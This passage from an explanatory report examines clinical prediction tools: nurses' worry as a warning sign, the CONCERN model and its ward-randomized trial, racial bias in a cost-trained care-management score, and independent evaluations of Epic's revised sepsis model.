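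Some of them nevertheless got worse and then recovered on the ward. To find these patients, three reviewers who did not know the nurse's rating examined the 492 cases in which a nurse had identified a possible deterioration. At least two of the three agreed with the nurse in 380 cases (77%). Nurses with less than a year's experience were right in 68% of their cases, compared with 79% for the rest. The reviewers looked only at cases that nurses had raised, so the 77% is a positive predictive value and does not measure how many deteriorating patients the nurses missed.

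*Surgical ward nurses' responses to worry*, a Dutch study, raises the possibility that relying on worry could lead to unnecessary calls for help. The other 112 cases at the Mayo Clinic roughly indicate how often that might happen. In a hundred beds, fewer than one in four of the nurses' suspicions were unfounded, a much lower false-alarm rate than any score in the Yale table had. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the reviewers counted milder deterioration than the Yale study did.

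Two features of the Mayo study probably made the nurses look better than they were. Nurses could raise a rating at any time, including minutes before a transfer, when the patient was obviously very ill. Their worry could also cause the outcome. They contacted a doctor or another senior clinician, who could then arrange the transfer, in 97% of cases when a rating rose to 3 and 98% when it rose to 4. Orders raised the first sepsis model's apparent accuracy in a similar way.

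Romero-Brufau and colleagues point out that the nurses' AUROC was higher than those of most published early warning scores. The comparison is indirect, because they did not calculate a score for the same patients.

The researchers also had charge nurses, who supervise a unit, rate some of the same patients. The two nurses agreed on whether a patient was deteriorating in 93% of 611 patient-shifts. Nearly all patients were stable, so agreement would be high even by chance. Two nurses who each picked 4% of patients at random as deteriorating would agree about 92% of the time.

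### Worry added to a vital-sign score

A Dutch team tested nurses' worry and a deterioration score on the same patients. The Dutch Early Nurse Worry Indicator Score breaks worry down into nine signs. The commentary *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition* lists these as changes in breathing, circulation or mental state, shivering, agitation, pain, an unexpected course of illness, the patient's own feeling of being unwell, and the nurse's subjective observations. Nurses on three surgical wards of a teaching hospital recorded these signs once per shift and whenever they felt worried. The outcome was an unplanned move to intensive or high-dependency care, or an unexpected death.

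Adding the nine signs to a score based on vital signs improved its predictions. This shows that the nurses had noticed something the vital signs did not capture, but it does not show that nurses alone would have done better than the score. The commentary notes that a score can miss a heart attack, since the patient may need emergency care with a NEWS below 5. The Dutch study is also limited because it left out medical wards and because worried nurses could bring about a transfer, as they could at the Mayo Clinic.

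Neither study shows that ward nurses predict deterioration better than a machine-learning score on the same patients. The Minneapolis physicians' success against sepsis tools does not answer the question either, because they were judging a single diagnosis on arrival. More recent research has tended to combine nurses' judgment with machine-learning scores. For instance, *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) uses measurements and signs of nurses' concern in the same machine-learning models.

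A nurse can be right about a patient without changing the patient's care. At the Mayo Clinic, the clinicians whom nurses contacted were usually physician assistants, nurse practitioners or junior doctors. They came to see the patient in 38% of the cases in which the nurse's worry had risen to 3, and in 43% of those in which it had risen to 4. Some of the other patients may have had a visit from the rapid response team, or a doctor may have given orders by phone.

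### How CONCERN infers worry from charting

CONCERN stands for Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses. Its developers, at Columbia University, Mass General Brigham and elsewhere, wanted to use nurses' worry without giving them another form to fill in. Worried nurses, as CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients* puts it, "change how they measure the patient," and the developers relied on those changes.

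Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues (2021), in *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, describe how the second version of the model works. It counts what nurses recorded over the past 12 hours and when, but not the readings themselves. A pulse of 70 and a pulse of 130 count the same. The inputs include:

- how often nurses measured each vital sign, and whether they did so at a usual or an unusual hour
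- comments that nurses attached to a reading
- medicines given as needed, and scheduled medicines withheld
- how often nurses wrote notes, and whether the notes mention any of 21 topics, such as chest pain or an abnormal mental state

The developers needed nurses to explain some of the patterns. For example, comments on oxygen readings were a strong predictor because nurses often use them to tell a doctor that they keep turning up a patient's oxygen to hold the reading steady, which the reading alone would not show.

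Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2021) explain in their trial protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, that they chose a model based on logistic regression partly because clinicians wanted to understand the results. The software shows the score as a colour beside the patient's name in the electronic record. The team set the thresholds so that 2% to 3% of patients would be red and 20% to 25% yellow. The rest are green, except new arrivals, who stay grey for their first 12 hours. Clicking the colour opens a page with the factors behind it and the trend over the past 72 hours.

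### CONCERN against MEWS and NEWS

Rossetti and colleagues compared CONCERN with MEWS and NEWS on the same patients, using records from 2015 to 2018. The outcome was whichever of these came first: death, cardiac arrest, an unplanned move to intensive care, a rapid response call or sepsis. In a statistical model that included all three scores, a red CONCERN score was associated with 6.7 times the event rate of a green one. A high MEWS was associated with a 1.7-fold increase in the rate, and a high NEWS with a 1.6-fold increase.

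MEWS and NEWS use many of the same vital signs, so including both in one model lowers the estimated effect of each. But even a patient who was high on both would have only about 2.8 times the rate of a patient who was low on both (1.74 × 1.59). CONCERN therefore contained information that the vital-sign scores lacked. Part of its advantage may come from the choice of outcome, because a worried nurse both charts more and calls the rapid response team.

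The developers often say CONCERN detects deterioration 42 hours earlier than MEWS. The figure comes from likelihood ratios. A red CONCERN score was about as informative about an event 48 hours later as a high MEWS or NEWS was about an event 6 hours later, and 42 is the difference. It does not mean that a typical patient's CONCERN score turned red 42 hours before their MEWS or NEWS became high. Vital-sign scores can also warn early. At Yale, the median patient who deteriorated had first reached a NEWS of 5 about 31 hours beforehand.

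*Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Columbia University Irving Medical Center's announcement of the trial results, similarly claims that CONCERN detected deterioration "nearly two days earlier than traditional methods". The trial's results for patients are much stronger evidence than this figure.

### The randomized trial

The trial ran for a year at two health systems and was published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. The researchers randomly assigned whole wards either to display the CONCERN colours or to continue with usual care. If they had assigned individual patients instead, nurses would have seen the colours for only some of their patients, and what they learned from those might have changed how they treated the rest. The trial covered 74 wards and 60,893 hospital encounters, about half of them with CONCERN, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause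 deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%*.

| Outcome | Result on wards with CONCERN, compared with usual care |
|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.55% compared with 0.95%; risk 35.6% lower |
| Length of stay | 11.2% shorter, or more than half a day |
| Sepsis | Risk 7.5% lower |
| Transfer to intensive care | About 25% more likely |

The death rates come from NEJM Journal Watch, which calculates that one death was avoided for every 250 patients. If the two groups were equal in size, there were roughly 170 deaths with CONCERN and 290 without it. The raw rates give a 42% reduction, so the 35.6% figure presumably includes an adjustment for differences between wards.

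The increase in unplanned transfers to intensive care is harder to interpret, because the trial protocol listed such transfers among the bad outcomes that CONCERN should reduce. Since deaths fell, the most likely explanation is that staff moved patients sooner, while intensive care could still help them. Edelson and colleagues mention that the introduction of an earlier version of eCART also coincided with more and earlier transfers and lower mortality. Transfers can therefore be a misleading outcome in studies of accuracy, because an alert that works may cause more of them.

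A fall of more than a third in deaths is a very large effect for a coloured icon, so the result calls for caution. Staff knew which wards had CONCERN, and they had received training that may have made them more alert. With 74 wards, the two groups could also have had somewhat different patients by chance. The trial compared CONCERN with usual care, so it cannot show whether CONCERN works better than a well-run system based on NEWS. *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, a 2026 review, found 21% lower odds of death after hospitals introduced those scores. However, eight of its 11 studies simply compared the periods before and after, and the review rates the evidence as low-certainty.

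### Why reading clinicians' behaviour can help on a ward

The first Epic Sepsis Model used doctors' orders as inputs and often alerted clinicians who had already acted. CONCERN relies even more on clinicians' behaviour, but it passes one person's concern to colleagues who may not share it yet.

A night nurse might, for example, be uneasy about a man recovering from bowel surgery. She checks him at 1:00, 2:00 and 3:30, although the ward requires a check only every four hours. She also withholds his blood pressure tablet and notes in a comment that she has turned up his oxygen. His MEWS does not change. The doctor on call is covering three wards and has no time to read comments, but she sees his name turn yellow on her patient list and goes to examine him. The doctor learns from the colour that someone is worried, which the nurse already knew.

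Better communication is a plausible explanation for the trial's result. Rossetti and colleagues, who developed CONCERN, found that doctors move between wards, have little time to read nurses' documentation, and rarely view the comments in which nurses record concern. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, a 2026 meta-analysis of randomized trials, notes that the effect of any such system may depend on every step from measurement to response. The trial did not test which of these steps CONCERN improved.

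The same design gives CONCERN a weakness that NEWS does not have. If no nurse has noticed a problem, there is no extra charting to count, and the patient may stay green while his blood pressure falls. The same could happen on a short-staffed ward, where worried nurses may be too busy to chart as much. A new rule requiring hourly checks for everyone could make stable patients appear to be at risk.

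Charting also varies between hospitals. The two health systems that supplied the development data used different record systems, and one held about 5,600 data points per patient while the other had about 1,000. CONCERN's developers had years of data from both health systems before the trial began there. A hospital elsewhere would need to check that its nurses' charting means the same thing as it did in those two systems before relying on the colours.

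## A risk score that used cost in place of illness

Some hospitals use risk scores that cover the next year to help staff decide which patients should get extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely sold such score using data from 2013 to 2015. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's health care costs, and it predicted them well. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, because the health system had spent less on them than on equally sick White patients. Doctors reviewed many of the patients before they were enrolled for extra care, but their decisions corrected little or none of the error.

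### How the score chose patients

The product was Impact Pro, from UnitedHealth Group, according to Government Technology. Health systems used it to choose patients for care management programs, which give people with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are limited because the programs are expensive. By industry estimates, risk scores of this type covered about 200 million people a year in the United States.

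The software predicted a patient's total medical costs in the current year using their age, sex and insurance claims from the previous year, but not their race. The claims included diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs.

The hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied used two risk score thresholds. The system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. For those above the 55th percentile, it sent the primary care doctor information from the patient's records and claims, with a prompt to consider whether the program would help.

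The sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital, all insured. They supplied 100,009 patient-years of data, where a patient-year is one patient's data for one calendar year.

### Sicker at the same score

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions, whole sample | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Yearly cost, whole sample | $8,442 | $7,540 |
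| Yearly cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Yearly cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar healthcare costs, so the score had no obvious racial bias in predicting cost. But at the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients.

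As the first two rows show, the difference arose because Black patients had 58% more conditions than White patients, but their care cost only 12% more. Obermeyer and colleagues found that, among patients with the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Black patients had less inpatient surgery and saw fewer specialists, but more of their costs came from emergency visits and dialysis.

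The researchers list possible reasons, including poor transport, work or child care that leaves no time for appointments, distrust of the health system, and doctors' treatment of Black patients. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor. More patients accepted recommended preventive care from a Black doctor. The researchers did not measure how much each reason contributed.

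A count of chronic conditions is itself a proxy, because a condition enters the record only after someone diagnoses it. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) illustrates the problem with a national survey that gave everyone a blood test for diabetes. A model trained on doctors' diagnoses underestimated the risk of diabetes in every group, especially in Black, Asian and Hispanic people. If the hospital's records had the same fault, the true gap in illness was wider than the recorded gap of one condition. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had worse diabetes, hypertension, kidney function and anaemia.

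The researchers simulated a selection without the gap to estimate how many places it affected. They repeatedly replaced a White patient above the 97th percentile with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That often-quoted figure is not what a better score would have achieved, because the swaps used illness recorded during the year the score was supposed to predict, which no hospital could have known in advance. The swaps also went in only one direction, so a very sick White patient below the threshold never gained a place.

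### Why testing against cost could not reveal the fault

Suppose that a health system spends a fixed amount, k, on each chronic condition a patient has. For patients whose predicted cost is r, and whose costs turn out as predicted:

conditions = r / k

If spending per condition is $10,000 for White patients and $8,000 for Black patients, a predicted cost of $40,000 means four conditions in a White patient and five in a Black patient. Comparing predicted with actual costs would show no error in either group. A more accurate cost model would not close the gap, and external validation at a second hospital with the same spending pattern would not detect it, because the test would repeat the mistake made in training. The same would happen if developers trained and tested a sepsis model on billing codes.

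Cost was also the usual standard for judging these products. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten of the most widely used, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reports that, after the study came out, UnitedHealth said the researchers had confirmed that its model was "highly predictive of cost". This was true but did not answer the criticism that cost is a poor measure of need.

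Testing the score against illness can reveal the fault if someone looks beyond the overall average. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, re-examined the score in synthetic records that the original team had released in place of real ones to protect patients' privacy. They first converted each score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The average prediction was almost exactly right (1.35 conditions predicted and 1.36 observed), as expected, because they had fitted the conversion to the same outcome in another part of the data.

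The researchers then grouped patients with similar medical histories. In the sickest third, mostly people with hypertension and many earlier conditions, the score underestimated illness by 0.78 conditions. In the four healthier groups, it overestimated illness by 0.19 to 0.72 conditions. The sickest third included 49% of Black patient-years and 33% of White ones.

The racial gap therefore arose partly because the score understated the illness of very sick people of both races, and more Black patients were very sick. A gap between Black and White patients also remained within the sickest group. These results come from synthetic data and a conversion that hospitals did not use, so the exact sizes of the gaps matter less than the pattern.

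### What doctors did with the score

Doctors who knew their patients well might have enrolled the sicker ones despite the score's mistakes. Obermeyer and colleagues checked this by comparing actual enrolment (1.3% of patient-years) with four simulated ways of filling the same number of places. "Predicted illness" in the table comes from a model they trained to predict chronic conditions.

| How the places were filled | Black share of those enrolled | Share of all chronic conditions |
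|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| By predicted illness among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| By predicted cost among all patients | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| By predicted illness among all patients | 29.2% | 7.6% |

Among patients with similar scores, selecting those predicted to be sickest would have raised the share of enrolled patients who were Black by 8.6 percentage points compared with selecting at random. Actual enrolment raised it by 0.9 points, about a tenth as much. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias.

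Even that may overstate the correction. The difference between 19.2% and 18.3% could easily be due to chance (P = 0.83). With only about 1,300 enrolled patient-years, random variation would typically shift the share by about one point. Another table in the same paper lists the program's Black share as 18.2%, which would leave no correction.

The last column covers patients of every race. Enrolled patients accounted for no larger a share of the hospital's chronic illness than randomly chosen patients with similar scores would have. A model using the same records could have nearly doubled that share while selecting the same number of patients from each score level.

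This does not prove that the doctors judged illness poorly. The Minneapolis physicians had estimated each patient's likelihood of sepsis, but nobody asked these doctors to rank patients by how ill they were. Enrolment also depended on administrative rules, such as which practice a patient attended and whether they lived in a nursing home. Automatic identification did not guarantee enrolment, since about 3% of patients were above the 97th percentile, more than twice the share who enrolled.

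The doctors may also have been trying to choose the patients who would benefit most. A patient who has five well-controlled conditions may need a care manager less than one who has two conditions and keeps missing appointments. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) uses the term "omitted payoffs bias" for when people care about things that a model's target leaves out. The study did not record the doctors' reasons, but if they considered such things, a count of conditions would understate how well they chose.

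Still, a doctor's review could not be relied on to correct the score's errors. Doctors were prompted to consider enrolment only for patients above the 55th percentile, so a sick patient whose low spending put her below it was unlikely to get a review. A doctor who reviews a few dozen patients one at a time would also have little chance of noticing the fault, which was a difference of about one condition between the averages of two groups with the same score.

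Doctors may not have known what the score measured, either. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that clinicians may not have realized that a Black patient's low score could reflect undertreatment. Nobody surveyed them, so this is a guess, but it is hard to tell from a label such as "risk" that the number is a forecast of spending.

The conditions that lowered spending on Black patients could also have limited what their doctors knew about them. Black patients averaged 4.3 outpatient visits a year, compared with 4.9 for White patients, even though they had more chronic illness. A primary care doctor who seldom sees a patient has less information for correcting the score.

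### Retraining with other labels

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the rest. The models differed only in the label they were trained to predict. "Avoidable cost" means the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. The table covers the patients in the top 3% of each model's scores.

| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black share of patients |
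|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share, from 14.1% to 26.7%. The 26.7% figure is a more realistic guide than the simulated 46.5%, because the new model used only information available beforehand. The model trained on chronic conditions also captured 41% more of those conditions than the one trained on total cost, which is not a trivial difference, although the researchers describe the models' accuracy as similar.

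Predicting cost made some sense, since the program was partly meant to save money. But care management works mostly by preventing crises that lead to hospital stays, and it raises some other costs, such as primary care. Avoidable cost would therefore fit the program's purpose better than total cost, and predicting it also selected sicker patients and more Black patients. None of the three labels measures how much a patient would gain from the program. Health systems assume that patients with the greatest needs will gain the most.

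A hospital that has only cost data may still be able to improve its score by leaving out some predictors. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) used the released data to train simple and complex models of future cost. The simpler model was better at ranking patients with high medical needs above patients with high expected spending, which made the selection both more accurate and fairer.

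This seems to conflict with a later warning from Obermeyer and others, quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), that a score aimed at a biased proxy will be biased whatever inputs it uses. Both can be true if using fewer inputs reduces the bias without removing it. Switching to a better label, when one exists, is the more direct remedy.

Using a single error rate to correct the cost label would be risky. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) compared high cost with a high number of chronic conditions in the released data, and found that false positive and false negative rates differed substantially between enrolled and unenrolled patients. An adjustment estimated in one group could therefore be wrong for the other.

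### The maker's response and later evidence

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the maker after finishing their analysis. The company repeated it on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide and got the same result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the predictors and the training method but replaced cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

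The 84% figure is for a rebuilt score on the company's data. The paper presents the rebuilt score as a first step towards a new version and does not report whether it changed who enrolled.

Optum, the UnitedHealth business that developed the score, publicly thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading". According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the company said that the cost model was one of many things meant to guide selection, and that the most important was "the doctor's expertise". The enrolment figures are the best available test of that defence, and at this hospital they give it little support. In a letter dated October 25, 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the product was not discriminatory or stop using it.

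Other data suggest that the problem was not limited to one product. Singh and Ramamurthy (2019), in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, trained models to predict high spending in a nationally representative US survey and found the same kind of bias. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a method that compares possible labels for signs of distortion between groups. Its developers report that it detected the problem with using cost as a label from only 1,024 patients, about 3% of the data available to them.

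*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the 2019 findings came from one algorithm at one medical centre. The algorithm's maker replicated the findings about the score in national data, which largely answers this objection for the score. The findings about doctors still rest on enrolment decisions from a single health system, because the company's analysis covered only scores and illness.

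## The revised Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. In independent tests published in 2025 and 2026, it ranked patients by risk considerably better than the first version. It still raised several false alerts for each true one, and its AUROC was high partly because the tests included many emergency patients who were well enough to go home. None of the researchers asked doctors or nurses to estimate a patient's risk, so the tests cannot show whether the second version predicts sepsis better than clinicians do.

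### Changes to the method, label and inputs

According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, Epic began work on version 2 in February 2021, four months before the critical Michigan study appeared, and released it to customers in August 2022.

Version 2 is a gradient-boosted tree model. It is built from small decision trees added one at a time, each correcting some of the earlier trees' errors. Tuttle and colleagues report that the model has 66 inputs, selected from 900 candidates. Version 1 had 50, Epic's director of nursing said in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning*.

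Epic also changed the training label from billing codes to the Sepsis-3 definition. Its spokesperson told Becker's that Sepsis-3 did not exist when the company developed version 1. The definition appeared after the patients in the training data had left hospital, but two years before Epic released the model. The label no longer depends on how a hospital bills, but it still depends on clinicians' decisions to take cultures and give antibiotics.

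Version 1 used the same weights at every hospital, but Epic now recommends that each hospital train the model on its own patients. Dutta and colleagues report that at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, Epic fixed the model's structure, inputs and the settings that control the fitting. The hospital's team matched each input to the right field in its records, then trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from the first five months of 2023. Patrick Lyons, who led the study of version 1 in nine hospitals, told STAT (2022) that local training was likely to raise accuracy even at hospitals with very different patients.

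It is less clear what Epic did about antibiotics. In version 1, an antibiotic order raised the score directly. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* says company documents it obtained indicate that Epic was "reducing its reliance on clinician orders for antibiotics". Dutta and colleagues list administered medicines among version 2's inputs, whereas Epic's director of nursing had listed medication orders for version 1. If the model now responds to a dose instead of an order, a doctor's suspicion still affects the score, but only after a nurse has given the drug. None of these accounts establishes that Epic removed antibiotics altogether, and only Epic's customers can see the full specification.

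Version 2 may also pick up clinicians' suspicion from missing laboratory results, since its trees can work with missing values.

### Results in four health systems

The largest test of version 2 is the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, which covered 227,091 encounters at four US health systems between August 2023 and March 2025. Michigan and Oregon each contributed one large academic hospital, Emory contributed six academic and community hospitals in Georgia, and MetroHealth is a safety-net hospital in Cleveland, which treats many patients with little money or insurance. All four retrained version 2 on their own records before switching it on. Version 1 kept running without alerting anyone, so the researchers could compare the two versions on the same patients.

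The researchers used the Sepsis-3 definition and discarded every score generated after a patient had met it. For each health system, they found the threshold at which version 2 flagged 60% of the patients with sepsis. The PPV, warning times and number of flagged scores in the table are based on each system's threshold.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
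| Share with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians' first sepsis order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score that catches 60% of sepsis | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis, patients caught | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Flagged scores for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

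Version 1 had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84 on these patients, and version 2 did better at every site and every threshold. At the same sensitivity, version 1's PPV was between 7% and 14%, which means 6 to 13 false alerts for each true one. Version 2 roughly halved that, to between 3 and 7. Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic’s sepsis model faces scrutiny* quotes an Epic spokesperson as saying that organizations using version 2 had seen fewer false positives, and this comparison supports the claim.

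The results also agree with Epic's own figures, unlike most of the results for version 1. Epic gave Wong and colleagues AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites. Dutta and colleagues cite AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.88 from Epic, along with a PPV of 14% to 20% at a sensitivity of 60%. They measured a PPV of 20% at that sensitivity.

Even after retraining, the same alert threshold caught different shares of sepsis cases at different hospitals. A threshold of 14 at Michigan caught the same share as a threshold of 37 at Emory. At Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its patients with sepsis, and Emory more than 60%.

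The last row of the table is less favourable to the model than the PPV. It counts individual scores, which the model produces every 15 minutes, so one patient who stays above the threshold for six hours contributes 24. Wong and colleagues describe the figures as 21 to 35 alerts that staff would have to manage or silence to catch one case within the next 12 hours. That does not mean examining 35 different patients. For a hospital that uses the score to put patients on a watch list for their whole stay, the number is 4 to 8.

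### How patients who go home raise the AUROC

Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 silently in the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham between March and August 2024. Its AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on the definition of sepsis. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, it was 0.89 across all visits but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department.

The overall figure is a weighted average of the AUROCs against different groups of patients without sepsis. If a share w of the patients without sepsis went home from the emergency department, then:

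overall AUROC = w × (AUROC against patients sent home) + (1 − w) × (AUROC against everyone else)

At Mass General Brigham, w was about 70%. Suppose that a patient with sepsis typically outranks 95% of the people who went home but only 75% of the others without sepsis. The overall AUROC is then 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.75, or 0.89. The 95% and 75% are invented, but they show how a model that distinguishes only modestly well between sick patients can have the overall AUROC that Dutta and colleagues found. If 90% of the patients without sepsis had gone home, the same model would have an AUROC of 0.93.

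The AUROC for Sepsis-3 differed in the expected direction across most of the groups in the study:

| Group of visits | Share with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Went home from the emergency department | 0.3% | 0.92 |
| Admitted after an operation | 2.2% | 0.84 |
| Admitted directly | 10.2% | 0.80 |
| Admitted from the emergency department | 10.0% | 0.75 |
| Triage category: less urgent | 0.1% | 0.95 |
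| Triage category: urgent | 1.8% | 0.88 |
| Triage category: emergent | 5.0% | 0.86 |
| Triage category: immediate | 18.2% | 0.74 |

The model's performance also varied by hospital location. When the researchers assessed each score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. They attribute the decline to smaller differences between patients. Almost everyone in intensive care has abnormal vital signs or a failing organ, which makes it harder for the model to pick out those who will develop sepsis. Tuttle and colleagues found a similar contrast by age at Tufts Medicine, where the AUROC was 0.87 in patients under 34, of whom 0.7% had sepsis, and 0.75 in those over 69, of whom 7% did.

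A model's alerts can be correct more often in a group where its AUROC is lower. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, a threshold of 18 best balanced sensitivity and specificity. At that threshold, the model detected 69% of the patients with sepsis and had a PPV of 19.5%, compared with 11.4% at the best-balanced threshold for all visits. The PPV was higher because sepsis was more common among the admitted patients. But 36% of them reached the threshold, too many for a nurse to treat each alert as urgent.

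Easy cases probably also explain some of the variation in accuracy between the four health systems. The median visit lasted about five hours at Emory and MetroHealth, where the AUROC was highest, and about 22 hours at Michigan and 30 in Oregon. Short visits suggest that many patients went home from the emergency department. Wong and colleagues instead attribute the variation to where sepsis starts, because it is easier to predict when it starts outside hospital than on a ward. They may also be right, since 72% of cases at Emory began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. Either way, the model was least accurate at academic hospitals with very sick patients, as version 1 often had been.

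Currey and Tarabichi (2025) studied only the emergency department of a safety-net hospital. Tuttle and colleagues report a sample of 35,076 encounters, and Dutta and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 for version 2 and 0.77 for version 1. The 0.90 matches the emergency department figure from Mass General Brigham. It may not be independent of the four-system study, which Currey and Tarabichi helped write and which included a safety-net hospital.

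### Accuracy before clinicians' first orders

Version 1 had done no better than chance at Michigan once researchers excluded the scores that followed a clinician's order. Wong and colleagues ran a similar test on version 2, moving the cut-off for including scores to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture if that order came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. Among the sepsis patients the model identified, the median warning time before the first order was 1.4 hours at Emory, 3.2 at MetroHealth, 3.4 in Oregon and 7.1 at Michigan.

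This is the best evidence that version 2 does more than repeat clinicians' suspicions. But version 2's AUROC of 0.80 at Michigan is not directly comparable with version 1's 0.47 there, because the earlier test covered only admitted patients, while the new one included people who went home from the emergency department. In a fairer comparison, where both versions scored the same patients, version 1 also did worse than version 2 before clinicians' orders.

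Dutta and colleagues concluded that version 2 lost no significant accuracy when they counted only scores from before clinicians recognized sepsis, but their analysis supports this less strongly than it seems to. For Sepsis-3, they had already set onset at the first qualifying culture or antibiotic, so discarding scores from after those orders removed very little and could hardly have changed the AUROC. The same applies to the Adult Sepsis Event. SEP-1 defines onset by abnormal signs and organ dysfunction, so orders can come well before it, and there the AUROC did fall slightly.

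The lactate results are harder to interpret. Restricting the analysis to scores from before the first lactate order lowered the AUROC for Sepsis-3 from 0.89 to 0.75 but raised the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes PPV across different sensitivities, from 0.24 to 0.38. The second measure usually rises when the outcome is more common, so the restricted analysis may have kept mainly patients who had a lactate order at some point. Those patients are sicker and harder to tell apart. If so, the drop in AUROC reflects the change in the mix of patients more than leakage from the model using the order.

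An alert can also come before a doctor's order without detecting anything the doctor had overlooked. In a busy emergency department, a nurse may record a patient's pulse and temperature an hour before any doctor sees him. A score that uses those readings will come before the order even if the doctor recognizes sepsis as soon as she enters the room. The alert might still be useful, because it could move the patient up the queue.

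### Hour-by-hour results at Tufts

The least favourable result for version 2 comes from Tufts Medicine, where its AUROC averaged 0.62 when it was evaluated hour by hour, compared with 0.86 when it was evaluated using each patient's highest score. Dutta and colleagues found a much smaller drop, as did Wong and colleagues, who reported AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours.

The lack of local training at Tufts may account for some of the gap, but the method probably matters too. Tuttle and colleagues calculated an AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged them, so they compared each patient with sepsis only with others who had been in hospital equally long. Because many patients without sepsis had short stays, the later comparisons were mostly with those who stayed for days, and easy cases therefore had much less influence on the average.

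The other studies report one AUROC for all scores together. A model can raise this figure by giving high scores soon after arrival, when sepsis is most likely to begin. At Tufts, 72% of cases began in the first 12 hours. About 14% of scores in the first two hours reached the alert threshold, compared with 2% to 3% of later scores.

Many hospitals mute an alert for some hours after staff see it. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the average AUROC fell to 0.53. For example, a patient's score might cross the threshold at 2:00 and mute further alerts until 10:00. If she develops sepsis at 11:00, the first alert counts as false because it came nine hours early, and the later alerts that would have counted as correct are muted.

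The simulation may be too harsh, since a nurse who saw the 2:00 alert might have checked the woman more often all morning. But if the nurse had examined her at 2:00, found nothing and moved on, muting would have removed the more useful warning. Wong and colleagues also simulated eight hours of muting and found that it greatly reduced the number of alerts, though most of the remaining alerts were still false.

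### Possible causes of the improvement

Epic changed the model type, training label, inputs and use of local data at the same time, so comparing the versions cannot show which change helped. All four health systems had retrained version 2, and Wong and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how it would have performed without retraining. At Tufts, it had an AUROC of 0.86 without retraining, which is within the range of the four systems that did retrain. This suggests that local training was not the main reason for the better stay-level results. A hospital could test this properly by running the retrained and supplied versions on the same patients.

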